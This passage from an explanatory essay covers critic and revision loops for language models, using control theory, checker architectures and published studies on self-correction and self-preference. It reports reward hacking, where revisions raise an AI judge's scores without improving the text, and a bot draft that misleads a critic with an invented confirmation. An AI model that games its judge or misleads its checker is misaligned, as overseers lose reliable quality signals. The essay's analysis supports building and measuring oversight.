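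- A supervisor is *maximally permissive* if it disables only what it must to enforce the rule and remain nonblocking. Here, it disables payment until a member of staff approves. A supervisor that never allowed payment would also enforce the rule and close every case, but it would be stricter than necessary.

Wonham and colleagues explain that the theory needs the last requirement because a supervisor can often satisfy a rule trivially by disabling every controllable event. Similarly, a critic can achieve perfect recall by rejecting everything.

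A supervisor may also have to act early because some events are uncontrollable. If a bot shows its reply word by word, the customer has already seen "60 days" by the time a critic reads the finished draft. The critic has to run before the last step that software can stop.

A critic fits this theory better than Sheridan's, because it can disable one event, the release of a draft, but can't make the generator write a correct one. However, the theory derives its supervisor from an exact rule and an exact model of the plant, so the supervisor makes no mistakes within that model. The shop's critic accepts some wrong replies and rejects some correct ones, so it is neither safe nor maximally permissive.

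The critic may not be nonblocking either. The critic that checked simulation files approved only 1 of 12 valid ones, so it would leave most work unfinished if approval were the only way to finish. Limiting the number of rounds and then handing the case to staff ensures that every case ends, however the critic behaves.

A critic also differs from a control engineer's supervisor in that it writes a critique. When a reviser follows the critique automatically, the critic determines what happens next as well as withholding approval, which makes it a controller in Wonham's sense. Kumar and colleagues' critic without the instruction did its damage this way, by causing the reviser to turn correct answers into wrong ones. If it had only been able to withhold drafts, it could have delayed correct answers but not changed them.

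A critic can withhold a support reply, which can wait, but a moving car needs some steering command at every moment. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) therefore train guardrails that steer an agent towards a safe action instead of just flagging and blocking a dangerous one. In simulated driving and online shopping, these guardrails kept agents from colliding or going bankrupt while preserving task performance.

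### What happens when a refused model tries again

In classical supervisory control theory, an event that the supervisor disables doesn't occur. A language model, however, receives a refusal as an error message and can propose the same thing again, which takes another model call. Gu and Zhu (2026) show in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* that these repeated proposals can make the maximally permissive supervisor require far more model calls than a stricter one.

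Their example also works for the shop. Suppose a customer asks for a late refund. The bot quotes the policy and closes the case 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it tries to open a goodwill case, which the rules allow. In a goodwill case it should offer a voucher, but 90% of its proposals are cash refunds, which the rules forbid.

The maximally permissive supervisor lets the bot open the goodwill case, because this breaks no rule, and then refuses every cash refund. On average, the bot proposes a cash refund 0.9/0.1 = 9 times before it offers a voucher. It opens a goodwill case for one customer in five, so the supervisor makes an average of 1.8 refusals per customer.

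A stricter supervisor blocks every goodwill case the bot tries to open. The bot tries again after each block until it quotes the policy instead, so the supervisor blocks it an average of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times per customer.

In general, if *a* is the probability that the bot tries to open a goodwill case and *b* is the probability that it then proposes cash, the expected numbers of refusals are

*maximally permissive* = *a* × *b* / (1 − *b*)

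*stricter* = *a* / (1 − *a*)

The first number grows without limit as *b* approaches 1, while the second doesn't depend on *b*. With *a* still at 20%:

| Share of proposals for cash in a goodwill case | Refusals per customer, maximally permissive | Refusals per customer, stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 0.25 |

A cap on model calls limits usage but makes some cases fail because they run out of calls. With four calls per customer and *b* at 90%, this would happen in about 15% of cases under the permissive supervisor and 0.2% under the stricter one.

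These formulas assume that a refusal doesn't change what the model is likely to propose next. A good critique should change that, for example by telling the bot to offer a voucher. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a real model might adapt, repeat itself or give up. In Jiang and colleagues' study, most of the failed loops returned to an earlier draft word for word, even with exact feedback.

The formulas also count only refusals, so they leave out the fact that nobody gets a voucher under the stricter supervisor. The full model can include a penalty for a worse outcome, and a shop that valued its goodwill vouchers would have to set that penalty.

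For a critic, this suggests checking the plan as well as the draft. If a certain kind of outline nearly always leads to drafts that the critic rejects, rejecting the outline takes less computation. The developer would have to estimate from past runs how often this happens. In Gu and Zhu's method, a bad estimate can waste model calls but can't make the system unsafe, because the stricter supervisor only removes permissions.

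### Should the checker be simpler than what it checks?

Safety engineers often have to use components that are too complex to verify. A common solution is to let a simpler, more trustworthy component check them. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with two programs that sort a list. Engineers have proved that the slow one is correct but can't prove it for the fast one. They can still use the fast one safely:

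1. The fast program rearranges the list through a small verified component, which prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items.
2. The component checks that the finished list is in order.
3. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list.

The final list is correct however badly the fast program behaves. Sha's Simplex architecture extends the idea to physical systems, where it may be impossible to tell whether a command is the best one. Simplex instead rejects any command that might make the system unstable. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle.

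Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety*, call the two components the *doer* and the *checker*. The doer can be complex and unreliable if the checker is trustworthy and the doer can't overrule it. But simple checkers tend to be strict. A checker that requires a wide margin around obstacles may stop a self-driving car from entering a narrow alley that it would fit through.

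A critic model usually breaks this rule. It is often as complex as the generator, and nobody can prove which drafts it will accept, so developers can only estimate its error rates from samples. The generator can also in effect overrule the critic, because the critic reads what the generator writes. If the bot's draft says "Our manager has confirmed that you have 60 days", a critic that treats this as true will accept the wrong return period. The critic's instructions should therefore restrict it to facts from the source material, though it may not always follow them.

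The shop's validator does follow the rule, but it checks only the number of days. Koopman and colleagues warn that a system still relies on the doer for anything the checker doesn't cover, which here includes the misleading "Yes" on day 40. The validator is therefore reliable but has large gaps, while the critic is unreliable but has smaller ones. The shop can use both, as long as the critic's approval never overrides the validator's rejection.

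The shop can also help the validator catch more errors by making the bot supply evidence for its answer. *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars* (Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues, 2019) proposes a design in which the main controller has to present evidence that its next action is safe, and a simpler component checks that evidence. The shop's bot could fill in a form with the delivery date, the return period and whether the customer can still return the item. A short program could check the first two against the shop's records and calculate the third. The program would catch a wrong "yes" on day 40, but a critic would still have to check that the message to the customer agreed with the form.

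### When the critic returns nothing

Sometimes a critic gives no usable answer, because the service is down, the call takes too long or the reply is unreadable. A loop that releases the draft anyway *fails open*, and one that holds it *fails closed*. The payment desk that Handschuh and colleagues describe fails closed, which makes sense for payments but isn't always best. Failing open costs less when

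*p* × *W* < *H*

where *p* is the probability that the unchecked draft is wrong, *W* is the cost of sending a wrong reply, and *H* is the cost of holding a reply for staff. Suppose a wrong reply costs the shop $20 and a delay costs $1. With the original bot, which gets 10% of replies wrong, releasing an unchecked draft costs $2 on average, so the shop should hold it. With the newer bot, which gets 2% wrong, it costs $0.40, so the shop should send it.

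However, *p* must be the error rate among drafts the critic failed to check. A critic may time out mostly on long, complicated cases, where the bot also makes more mistakes. If the newer bot gets 8% of those cases wrong, an unchecked draft costs $1.60 on average, and the shop should hold it after all.

Another option is a simple fallback that is always correct, like Sha's slow sorting program. When the critic doesn't answer, the shop could send an exact copy of the returns policy and tell the customer that a member of staff will reply soon. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers don't need to verify a fallback controller in advance if the system checks its behavior as it runs. The shop still couldn't use a second language model as its fallback, because checking that model's reply would require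 the critic, which isn't answering.

The software also has to notice when the critic gives no answer. Gu and Zhu's system stops and calls a person when it observes an event that its model doesn't allow for, but they point out that an event it never observes can't trigger this. A timer detects a critic that doesn't respond. The software should also require an explicit "accept", because an empty list of complaints could mean either a good draft or a failed check.

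A critic that still responds but no longer works is harder to detect. Koopman and colleagues describe a computer that regularly signals that it is running, even though much of its software has crashed. Similarly, a critic with a broken prompt might return a correctly formatted "accept" for every draft. The shop could test for this by sending the critic the 60-day draft every hour and treating the critic as unavailable if it accepts.

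Retrying can also hide a partial failure. In one of the revision loops in *Science or Slop?* (2026), a model reviews up to 50,000 characters of a scientific paper. If its reply isn't in the required format, the software retries with the first 24,000 characters, and then with 14,000. This makes a usable review more likely, but the review may cover little more than a quarter of the text used in the first attempt, and it has no field to record this. If such a review decided whether to release a paper, an error in the omitted text could pass unchecked. The software should therefore store how much the critic read along with its verdict, and treat the rest as unchecked.

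## When does another round of revision help, and when does it do harm?

A revision loop can make the shop's replies worse even if its critic always answers, because it also changes some drafts that were already right. Another round helps if it repairs more drafts than it spoils, which depends partly on how many were right to begin with.

### One round

Let *p* be the share of drafts that are right before the round. The *error correction rate*, *c*, is the share of wrong drafts that the round makes right. The *error introduction rate*, *i*, is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. (It corresponds to the overshoot that Wu and colleagues describe.) After the round, the right drafts are the ones that stayed right plus the ones it repaired:

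*new accuracy* = *p* × (1 − *i*) + (1 − *p*) × *c*

The change in accuracy is (1 − *p*) × *c* − *p* × *i*, so the round helps only if

*c* / *i* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the ratio of correct drafts to wrong ones. For a model that is right 90% of the time, this ratio is nine, so the loop has nine chances to spoil a correct draft for every chance to fix a wrong one.

Suppose *c* is 0.20 and *i* is 0.03, and two bots each write 1,000 replies:

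| | Weak bot | Strong bot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the round | 50% | 90% |
| Wrong replies repaired | 100 of 500 | 20 of 100 |
| Right replies spoiled | 15 of 500 | 27 of 900 |
| Accuracy after the round | 58.5% | 89.3% |

The same loop helps the weak bot and harms the strong one.

The shop's critic could produce these rates. It rejects 80% of wrong replies and 5% of right ones. If the reviser repairs a quarter of the wrong replies it receives and spoils 60% of the right ones, *c* is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 and *i* is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. Both rates depend on the reviser as well as the critic, so the shop can't work them out from the critic's recall alone.

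The condition gets much harder to meet as the generator improves. *Correction and Corruption* points out that *c* must be more than 3 times *i* at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times *i* at 95%. At 95%, a round that spoils more than one right draft in 19 does harm even if it repairs every wrong one. The shop's newer bot is right 98% of the time, so *c* must be more than 49 times *i*. If *c* is 20%, *i* would have to be below about 0.4%.

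The rates also change with the information the reviser receives. In an experiment in the same paper, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading another model's worked solutions. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the roles were reversed, Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a programming experiment, Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and the program, and 100 when it also saw material written by Mistral.

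### Many rounds

If *c* and *i* stay the same, the formula can be applied again after each round. Accuracy stops changing when repairs and spoiled drafts balance, which happens at

*p*\* = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − *c* − *i*. With the rates above, the limit is 0.20/0.23, or 87.0%, and each round leaves 77% of the remaining distance:

| Rounds | Weak bot | Strong bot |
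|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 58.5% | 89.3% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 88.8% |
| 3 | 70.1% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 77.0% | 87.8% |
| 10 | 84.2% | 87.2% |

As with the thermostat, the limit doesn't depend on the starting point. Even a bot that began with perfect replies would fall to 87%. Doubling *c* or halving *i* would raise the limit to 93%, above the strong bot's starting point.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the same curve in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, where they call 1 − *i* the "confidence level" and *c* the "critique score". They measured both rates in a single round of self-correction and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy across eight models and eight datasets. They also gave Llama 3 8B sets of first answers ranging from 0% to 100% correct, and its accuracy converged to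 the same value each time. The revision prompt only asked the question again, so these experiments don't show whether accuracy would follow the same curve if the model were given a written critique.

The model treats the two rates as constant from round to round. Yang and colleagues found that they barely changed for Llama 3 8B, but their setup made this result more likely because each round used only the latest answer. In other loops, *c* may fall because the easy errors are fixed first. Suppose half of the wrong answers have a 40% chance of repair in each round and the other half can't be repaired. Then *c* is 20% in the first round, 15% in the second and about 11% in the third, so a forecast based on the first round would be too optimistic.

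The critic's behavior can also change from round to round. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested eight models in a loop where the model writes its reasoning in separate steps, judges its own answer, and restarts from just before the first step it thinks is wrong. Over successive rounds, the models rejected more of the wrong answers still in the loop, but also far more of the right ones. This is probably partly a selection effect, because answers the critic accepts leave the loop. The right answers that remain include some that the critic has already misjudged and may well misjudge again.

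Over the whole process, the loop repaired 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and spoiled 3.9% of the initially right ones. Samanta and colleagues describe this as fixing more than it breaks, which is true of the rates, but accuracy can still fall when enough answers start out right. If these averages applied to every model, the loop would raise accuracy only for models that start below about 73%.

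### Self-critique on reasoning problems

In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often fail to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. In one test, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems, but only 183 after a round of self-critique. *Correction and Corruption* uses these totals to calculate how many answers the round could have corrected or spoiled. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so it corrected at most nine and spoiled between 8 and 17. That puts *i*, the share of right answers spoiled, between about 4% and 9%, while *c*, the share of wrong answers corrected, could be anything from zero to 100%.

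Huang and colleagues also tried using the correct answers to decide which problems GPT-4 should revise, and its score rose to 195. GPT-4 revised only its wrong answers under this procedure, so it must have fixed four of its nine errors. It could fix some of its mistakes once something else had identified them.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research and found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to critique itself worked on general tasks. Revision worked when the critic had reliable outside feedback, such as the output of a code interpreter, or when developers had fine-tuned a model on a large amount of data. It also worked on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers can be checked part by part.

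The survey attributes some of the earlier optimism to unfair comparisons. Some experiments used the correct answer to guide the revision, which a deployed system can't do. Others began with weak drafts, for example by giving a search engine to the critic but not to the generator. An improvement then shows that search helps, but the generator might have done as well by searching before it wrote.

By 2026, the results were more mixed. In April, Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, applied the two-state model to self-critique on three datasets: GSM8K and MATH, which contain mathematics problems, and StrategyQA, which contains questions that need several steps of reasoning. They report results for seven models. Repeated revision raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and left o4-mini unchanged. GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. (The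 abstract says that four others did too, which would make eight models.)

The models that held steady or improved all had an error introduction rate (*i*) below 0.5%. This is consistent with the formula for a strong generator, since at 95% accuracy and a *c* of 10%, *i* has to be below 0.53% for revision to improve accuracy. A weaker generator could still improve with a much higher rate, so 0.5% isn't a general safety limit.

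Liu and Meng also tested a prompt that told the model to verify its answer before revising it. For GPT-4o-mini, this lowered *i* from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% rate can lower the score by at most 2 points per round, so the original loss presumably built up over several rounds. The prompt made almost no difference to models that already had a very low *i*. This is good evidence that unnecessary changes caused GPT-4o-mini's losses, but preventing them produced almost no improvement over the first answers. A larger improvement would need a higher *c*, which Liu and Meng think probably requires training.

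These results are for one model checking itself. A separate critic could have quite different rates, especially if it has information the generator lacked.

### Why the task matters

In June 2026, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues published more favorable results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They tested self-critique on logic problems, hard reasoning questions and word games, and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the models' results. The table shows some of the individual results. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, convert repairs and spoiled answers into *c* and *i*.

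| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | *c* | *i* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 73% | 0% |
| Logic formulas | Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |

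In the logic task, the model has to set each variable to true or false so that a formula is true. Finding the right values can be very hard, but checking them is easy because the model only has to substitute them into the formula. On this task, Claude Haiku corrected nearly three quarters of its wrong answers and kept all its right ones. On the reasoning questions, which are harder to check, it changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones.

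On the expert questions, from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the loop raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 6.5 points even though it spoiled almost two thirds of the right answers. Accuracy rose because only 13.5% of the answers were right to begin with, so there were few to spoil. At 50% initial accuracy, the same rates of correcting and spoiling answers would have lowered accuracy by 23 points.

This helps explain why the two 2026 studies seem to disagree. Many of Stav and colleagues' tests were hard enough that even a crude revision loop could improve the results. School mathematics problems like those in GSM8K leave little room for improvement, since GPT-4 already answered over 95% of Huang and colleagues' 2023 sample correctly. Among the reasoning tasks, the average gain also tended to be larger on those that two other language models rated as easier to verify, with a rank correlation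 of 0.65.

Revising for its own sake can also do harm when there is no single right answer. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Stav and colleagues suggest treating a revision rate this high as a warning that the prompt or the task needs adjusting. A shop could easily monitor its revision rate without knowing which replies are right.

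### How much have reasoning models changed this?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and they often check their own results along the way. The evidence suggests that most of their improvement over GPT-4 in 2023 is in the first answer rather than in self-critique.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find every point where a reasoning model reached an answer in its working, and treated everything after the first answer as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

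Usually, less than 2% of the reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. That percentage is of all reflections, including those on answers that were already right, so it isn't the error correction rate. But many reflections repeated a wrong answer. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, though a good critic should do the opposite.

Reflection was more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on solutions that contained different amounts of reflection. The models trained on the most scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the least. Nearly all of this difference came from better first answers, and extra reflection after the first answer contributed only 0.3 points.

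Two other studies found that late checks often fail to correct errors. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers by checking them afterwards, and all five corrections concerned formatting. Another reasoning model, QwQ, corrected none and made three right answers wrong. *FoE* (2026) found that about two thirds of the attempts at correction within a model's first solution fixed the error. In later solutions, most attempts only appeared to fix the error or left it unchanged.

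These studies cover checks a model makes within a single chain of reasoning, with its original reasoning still in context. A separate critic with a fresh context might do better. Still, the findings make GPT-5's loss of accuracy in Liu and Meng's test less surprising. If a model has already corrected its easier mistakes before answering, the remaining ones may be harder to find and fix.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) proposes this explanation after comparing models on 500 mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 was 66% accurate and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while DeepSeek was 94% accurate and corrected 16.7%. However, DeepSeek made only about 30 errors, so 16.7% is about five corrections, and a few more would have closed the gap. If the pattern is real, the worked case above overstates how much revision helps the strong bot, because it assumes the same *c* for both.

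Newer models don't necessarily lose accuracy when they revise. Stav and colleagues' strongest models, two versions of Gemini Pro, improved at least slightly on every benchmark, and o3-mini gained in Liu and Meng's test. But the gains were mostly small except on tasks that were easy to check. Developers have released stronger models since these experiments, so measuring *c* and *i* for a current model makes more sense than relying on either study's averages.

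### Drifting towards the critic's preferences

The two-state model works when an output is either right or wrong. Many texts also vary in quality, and a critic may score them on a scale. Many rounds of revision can then raise the score without improving the text.

Suppose the shop's critic gives higher scores to replies that sound helpful. A correct draft says that the return period for the headphones ended ten days ago. The reviser adds an apology, which raises the score and might please the customer. In the next round, it adds "we'd love to see what we can do for you". The score rises again, but the customer now expects a refund that the policy doesn't allow. Early on, the reviser can raise the score by fixing real faults. Once those are fixed, further gains are increasingly likely to come from changes that the critic scores highly but that don't meet the customer's needs.

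Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed this with college application essays. GPT-3.5 served as both author and judge. For each of 23 essays, the judge gave a score from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote the essay. This cycle ran five times. Human annotators with humanities backgrounds graded the results using the same rubric.

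The judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation kept improving, and were the only qualities on which the judge and the humans clearly agreed. Human scores for depth, detail and style stopped rising after one round or fell in later ones. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but the human scores rose too.

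The experiment also included a copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time and had no influence on the revisions. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so using a language model as a judge doesn't alone explain the inflated scores in the loop. When the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge in the loop clearly scored essays higher than humans did, and the gap grew when they shared more rounds. When one saw three earlier rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. This supports giving the critic a fresh context, although the study covers only old models and one kind of writing.

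A later study used experts to judge a longer loop. Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write advice for rice farmers using data from 28 fields in Japan. In each of ten rounds, the model decided what further analysis it needed, wrote code to carry it out, and rewrote the advice with the results. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models then scored all the versions from 1 to 7, in random order and without knowing which round each came from:

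| | First draft | Best round | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

The first three rounds made the advice much more useful. The first draft recommended "shallow flooding during hot periods", for example, while the third revision gave water depths in centimeters and temperatures at which to act. Later versions became long and hard to use. They also discussed costs more and more, although the data contained no costs, and both groups of judges rewarded this.

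The experts judged the last version worse than the first draft, but the language models judged it better, so a language model may underestimate the damage done by repeated revision. No critic's score guided these revisions, which shows that repeated revision can damage a text even when the model isn't being optimized for a judge's approval. All the versions came from a single run, so the best stopping point could easily be different for another topic or model.

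Rewriting the rubric may not fix a judge that rewards the wrong things. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that learned to imitate wording that a judge scored highly, because this raised the score more easily than being more precise. The paper also reports six rounds of attempts to bring a judge's scores closer to reference labels. Four rounds of tighter definitions and extra checks made no progress. The only gain came in the last round, when the judge had to write its reasons before giving a score.

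### When to stop

The best number of rounds is sometimes zero. Before turning on a loop, a developer can run one round on a sample of drafts with known answers, count the repaired and spoiled drafts, and skip the round if the formula predicts a loss in accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* tested this rule on the harmful combination from its arithmetic experiment, in which Llama 3.2 was given Mistral's solutions. The repair and spoiling rates from two sets of problems predicted a loss on the third at every level of difficulty. Skipping the round kept accuracy at 84.9% instead of letting it fall to 64.9%. This was an easy case because the round was so harmful. On school mathematics problems, the predicted gains and losses were only a few points, and the evidence was exploratory.

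Measuring *i* for a strong generator takes a large sample, because even a small *i* matters. If a round leaves all of 100 right drafts intact, *i* could still be as high as 3%. It takes about 600 right drafts with none spoiled to be 95% confident that *i* is below 0.5%. The sample should also resemble the work the loop will do. In the arithmetic experiment, average rates predicted accuracy to within about 0.8 points for the original mix of problems, but the typical prediction error rose to 7 points when all the problems were equally difficult. Estimating the rates separately for each level of difficulty roughly halved that error. A shop whose customers start asking about warranties instead of returns should measure the rates again.

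The loop should stop revising a draft once the critic accepts it. In the table of ten rounds above, every reply goes through every round, so right replies are put at risk each time. If the strong bot's accepted replies leave the loop instead, accuracy after the first round is still 89.3%, but only the 125 rejected replies remain in the loop, and 87 of them are now wrong. The next round therefore has many more wrong replies to repair than right ones to spoil, and it raises accuracy to 90.9%.

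That calculation assumes that the critic judges each revised reply afresh. If it again rejects every correct reply that it rejected before, accuracy after the second round is 89.9%, slightly below the bot's original 90%. This is another reason to pass a reply to staff when the same complaint returns.

For text that only a language model can judge, a limit of about three rounds fits the available evidence. The crop scientists preferred the third revision, and human readers saw little improvement in the essays after the first. The formula also predicts smaller gains with each round. The weak bot gains 8.5 points in the first round, 6.5 in the second, 5.0 in the third and 3.9 in the fourth. If a wrong reply costs the shop $20, the fourth round is worth about 78 cents per reply, so it is worthwhile only if the computing and delay cost less than that.

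A validator justifies more rounds of revision because it doesn't reject correct work. In Jiang and colleagues' word-count tests, even the strongest model kept improving well beyond the second revision. The loop can end as soon as every check passes, or when the drafts start to repeat. Critics that lack the source material justify fewer rounds, since Kumar and colleagues found that their feedback did most of its damage in the first round.

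The loop should also keep every draft, so that it can return the best one instead of the last. A judge that took no part in the revisions can choose it, but its ranking of the drafts is safer to use than its scores. In the rice study, the version the language models rated highest was only one round away from the crop scientists' favorite. But a rule that released any draft the language models scored at least 5 out of 7 would have approved the tenth revision, which the crop scientists liked least.

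## Does a different model catch what the first one misses?

Most of the evidence on revision so far comes from models checking their own work. A critic model from another company might do better because it had no part in writing the draft. But it learned from much of the same public text as the model that wrote the draft, so it could easily make the same mistakes.

### Errors in a model's own text

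A model often leaves an error in its own reply that it would correct in someone else's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error in two places. Suppose the question is "What is 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer is 3. In one version, the 3 is part of the user's message. In the other, it is the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

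*blind spot* = 1 − *accuracy with the error in the model's reply* / *accuracy with the error in the user's message*

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when the error is its own instead of the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, and 20% of the time after its own, has a blind spot of 75%. The average for 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain this gap, because the models corrected the same errors when a user made them.

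The blind spot probably exists because ordinary training examples rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections shrank it by 76.0%. Reasoning models, whose training data contains many corrections, had little or no blind spot.

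Most revision loops already avoid this problem because the software pastes the draft into the critic's prompt as if someone else had written it. The shop can get this benefit by opening a new conversation with the same model. But the benefit may be small. When Tsui presented errors that models had made themselves, rather than planted ones, as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

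### Do models favor their own writing?

Many studies have found that models rate their own answers above those of other models. This *self-preference* is hard to measure because a model that writes the best answers should rank them first. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, Claude Opus placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors', but outside judges also ranked Opus first. Two Qwen models seldom ranked their own answers first, but they placed them higher than outside judges did. By this comparison, every model in the study showed some self-preference.

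A model may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't identify the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On reading questions, Llama 4 Scout's average preference for its own wrong answers was 35.3%, only 6.5 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. Across experiments that reproduced four earlier studies, this control removed about 90% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

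Telling a judge who wrote something can itself bias the score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models score selections instead of written text, so that writing style couldn't reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring. A "self" label raised the scores and an "other" label lowered them, regardless of who had made the selection. A critic's prompt should therefore leave out the author's name.

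Models can still favor their own errors when the author is hidden. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images, then judge wrong answers from all six in a fresh context that didn't show who wrote them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepted 60% of the others' wrong answers, for example, would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

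The reason seems to be that a model which misreads an image once tends to misread it again. When Jin and colleagues asked the models the questions again without showing them the earlier wrong answer, 79.0% of the new answers repeated that error or were compatible with it. In a five-round loop, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and accepted, and the loop corrected at most 5.9%.

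Asking a narrower question worked better. The model first identified one visual detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer, and a fresh copy then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. The shop could similarly ask its critic how many days the returns page allows, then compare the number with the draft.

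How easily a critic catches errors also depends on the skill of the model that made them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which introduced the proof benchmark mentioned earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at finding errors in its own mathematics. But all three models compared caught the errors of the weakest one, Claude Sonnet 4, more easily than those of the two stronger models.

### One generator and three critics

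*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compares self-critique with critics from other model families (a family is a developer's line of related models, such as Gemini or Llama). The generator, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Three critics then read the same 100 solutions: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can solve almost none of these problems. When a critic rejected a solution, the generator read the critique and revised the solution once. A program, rather than a language model, compared the final number with the correct one.

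| Critic | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Same model | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The self-critic had by far the highest recall, but it rejected more than a third of the correct answers and its critiques led to fewer repairs. In one case, it rejected the correct answer, 17, because of an irrelevant fact about triangles, and the generator changed the answer to 7. This is the opposite of self-preference, so a model that reviews its own work can evidently be too harsh as well as too lenient, perhaps depending on the prompt.

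The generator kept its answer after 15 of the self-critic's 18 false rejections, and the three answers it changed all became wrong. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, accuracy would have fallen to 43%. The actual error correction rate was 19%, and the error introduction rate was 6%. By the formula for one round, a loop with those rates lowers the accuracy of any generator that is already right more than about 76% of the time.

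Llama 3.1 8B's reviews doubled the number of tokens used but changed none of the final answers. They often restated the solution in polished language and declared it correct. One review praised a solution for correctly calculating an area and reaching the final answer of 6, when the correct answer was 133. A developer who read only these reviews might think the critic was checking the work carefully.

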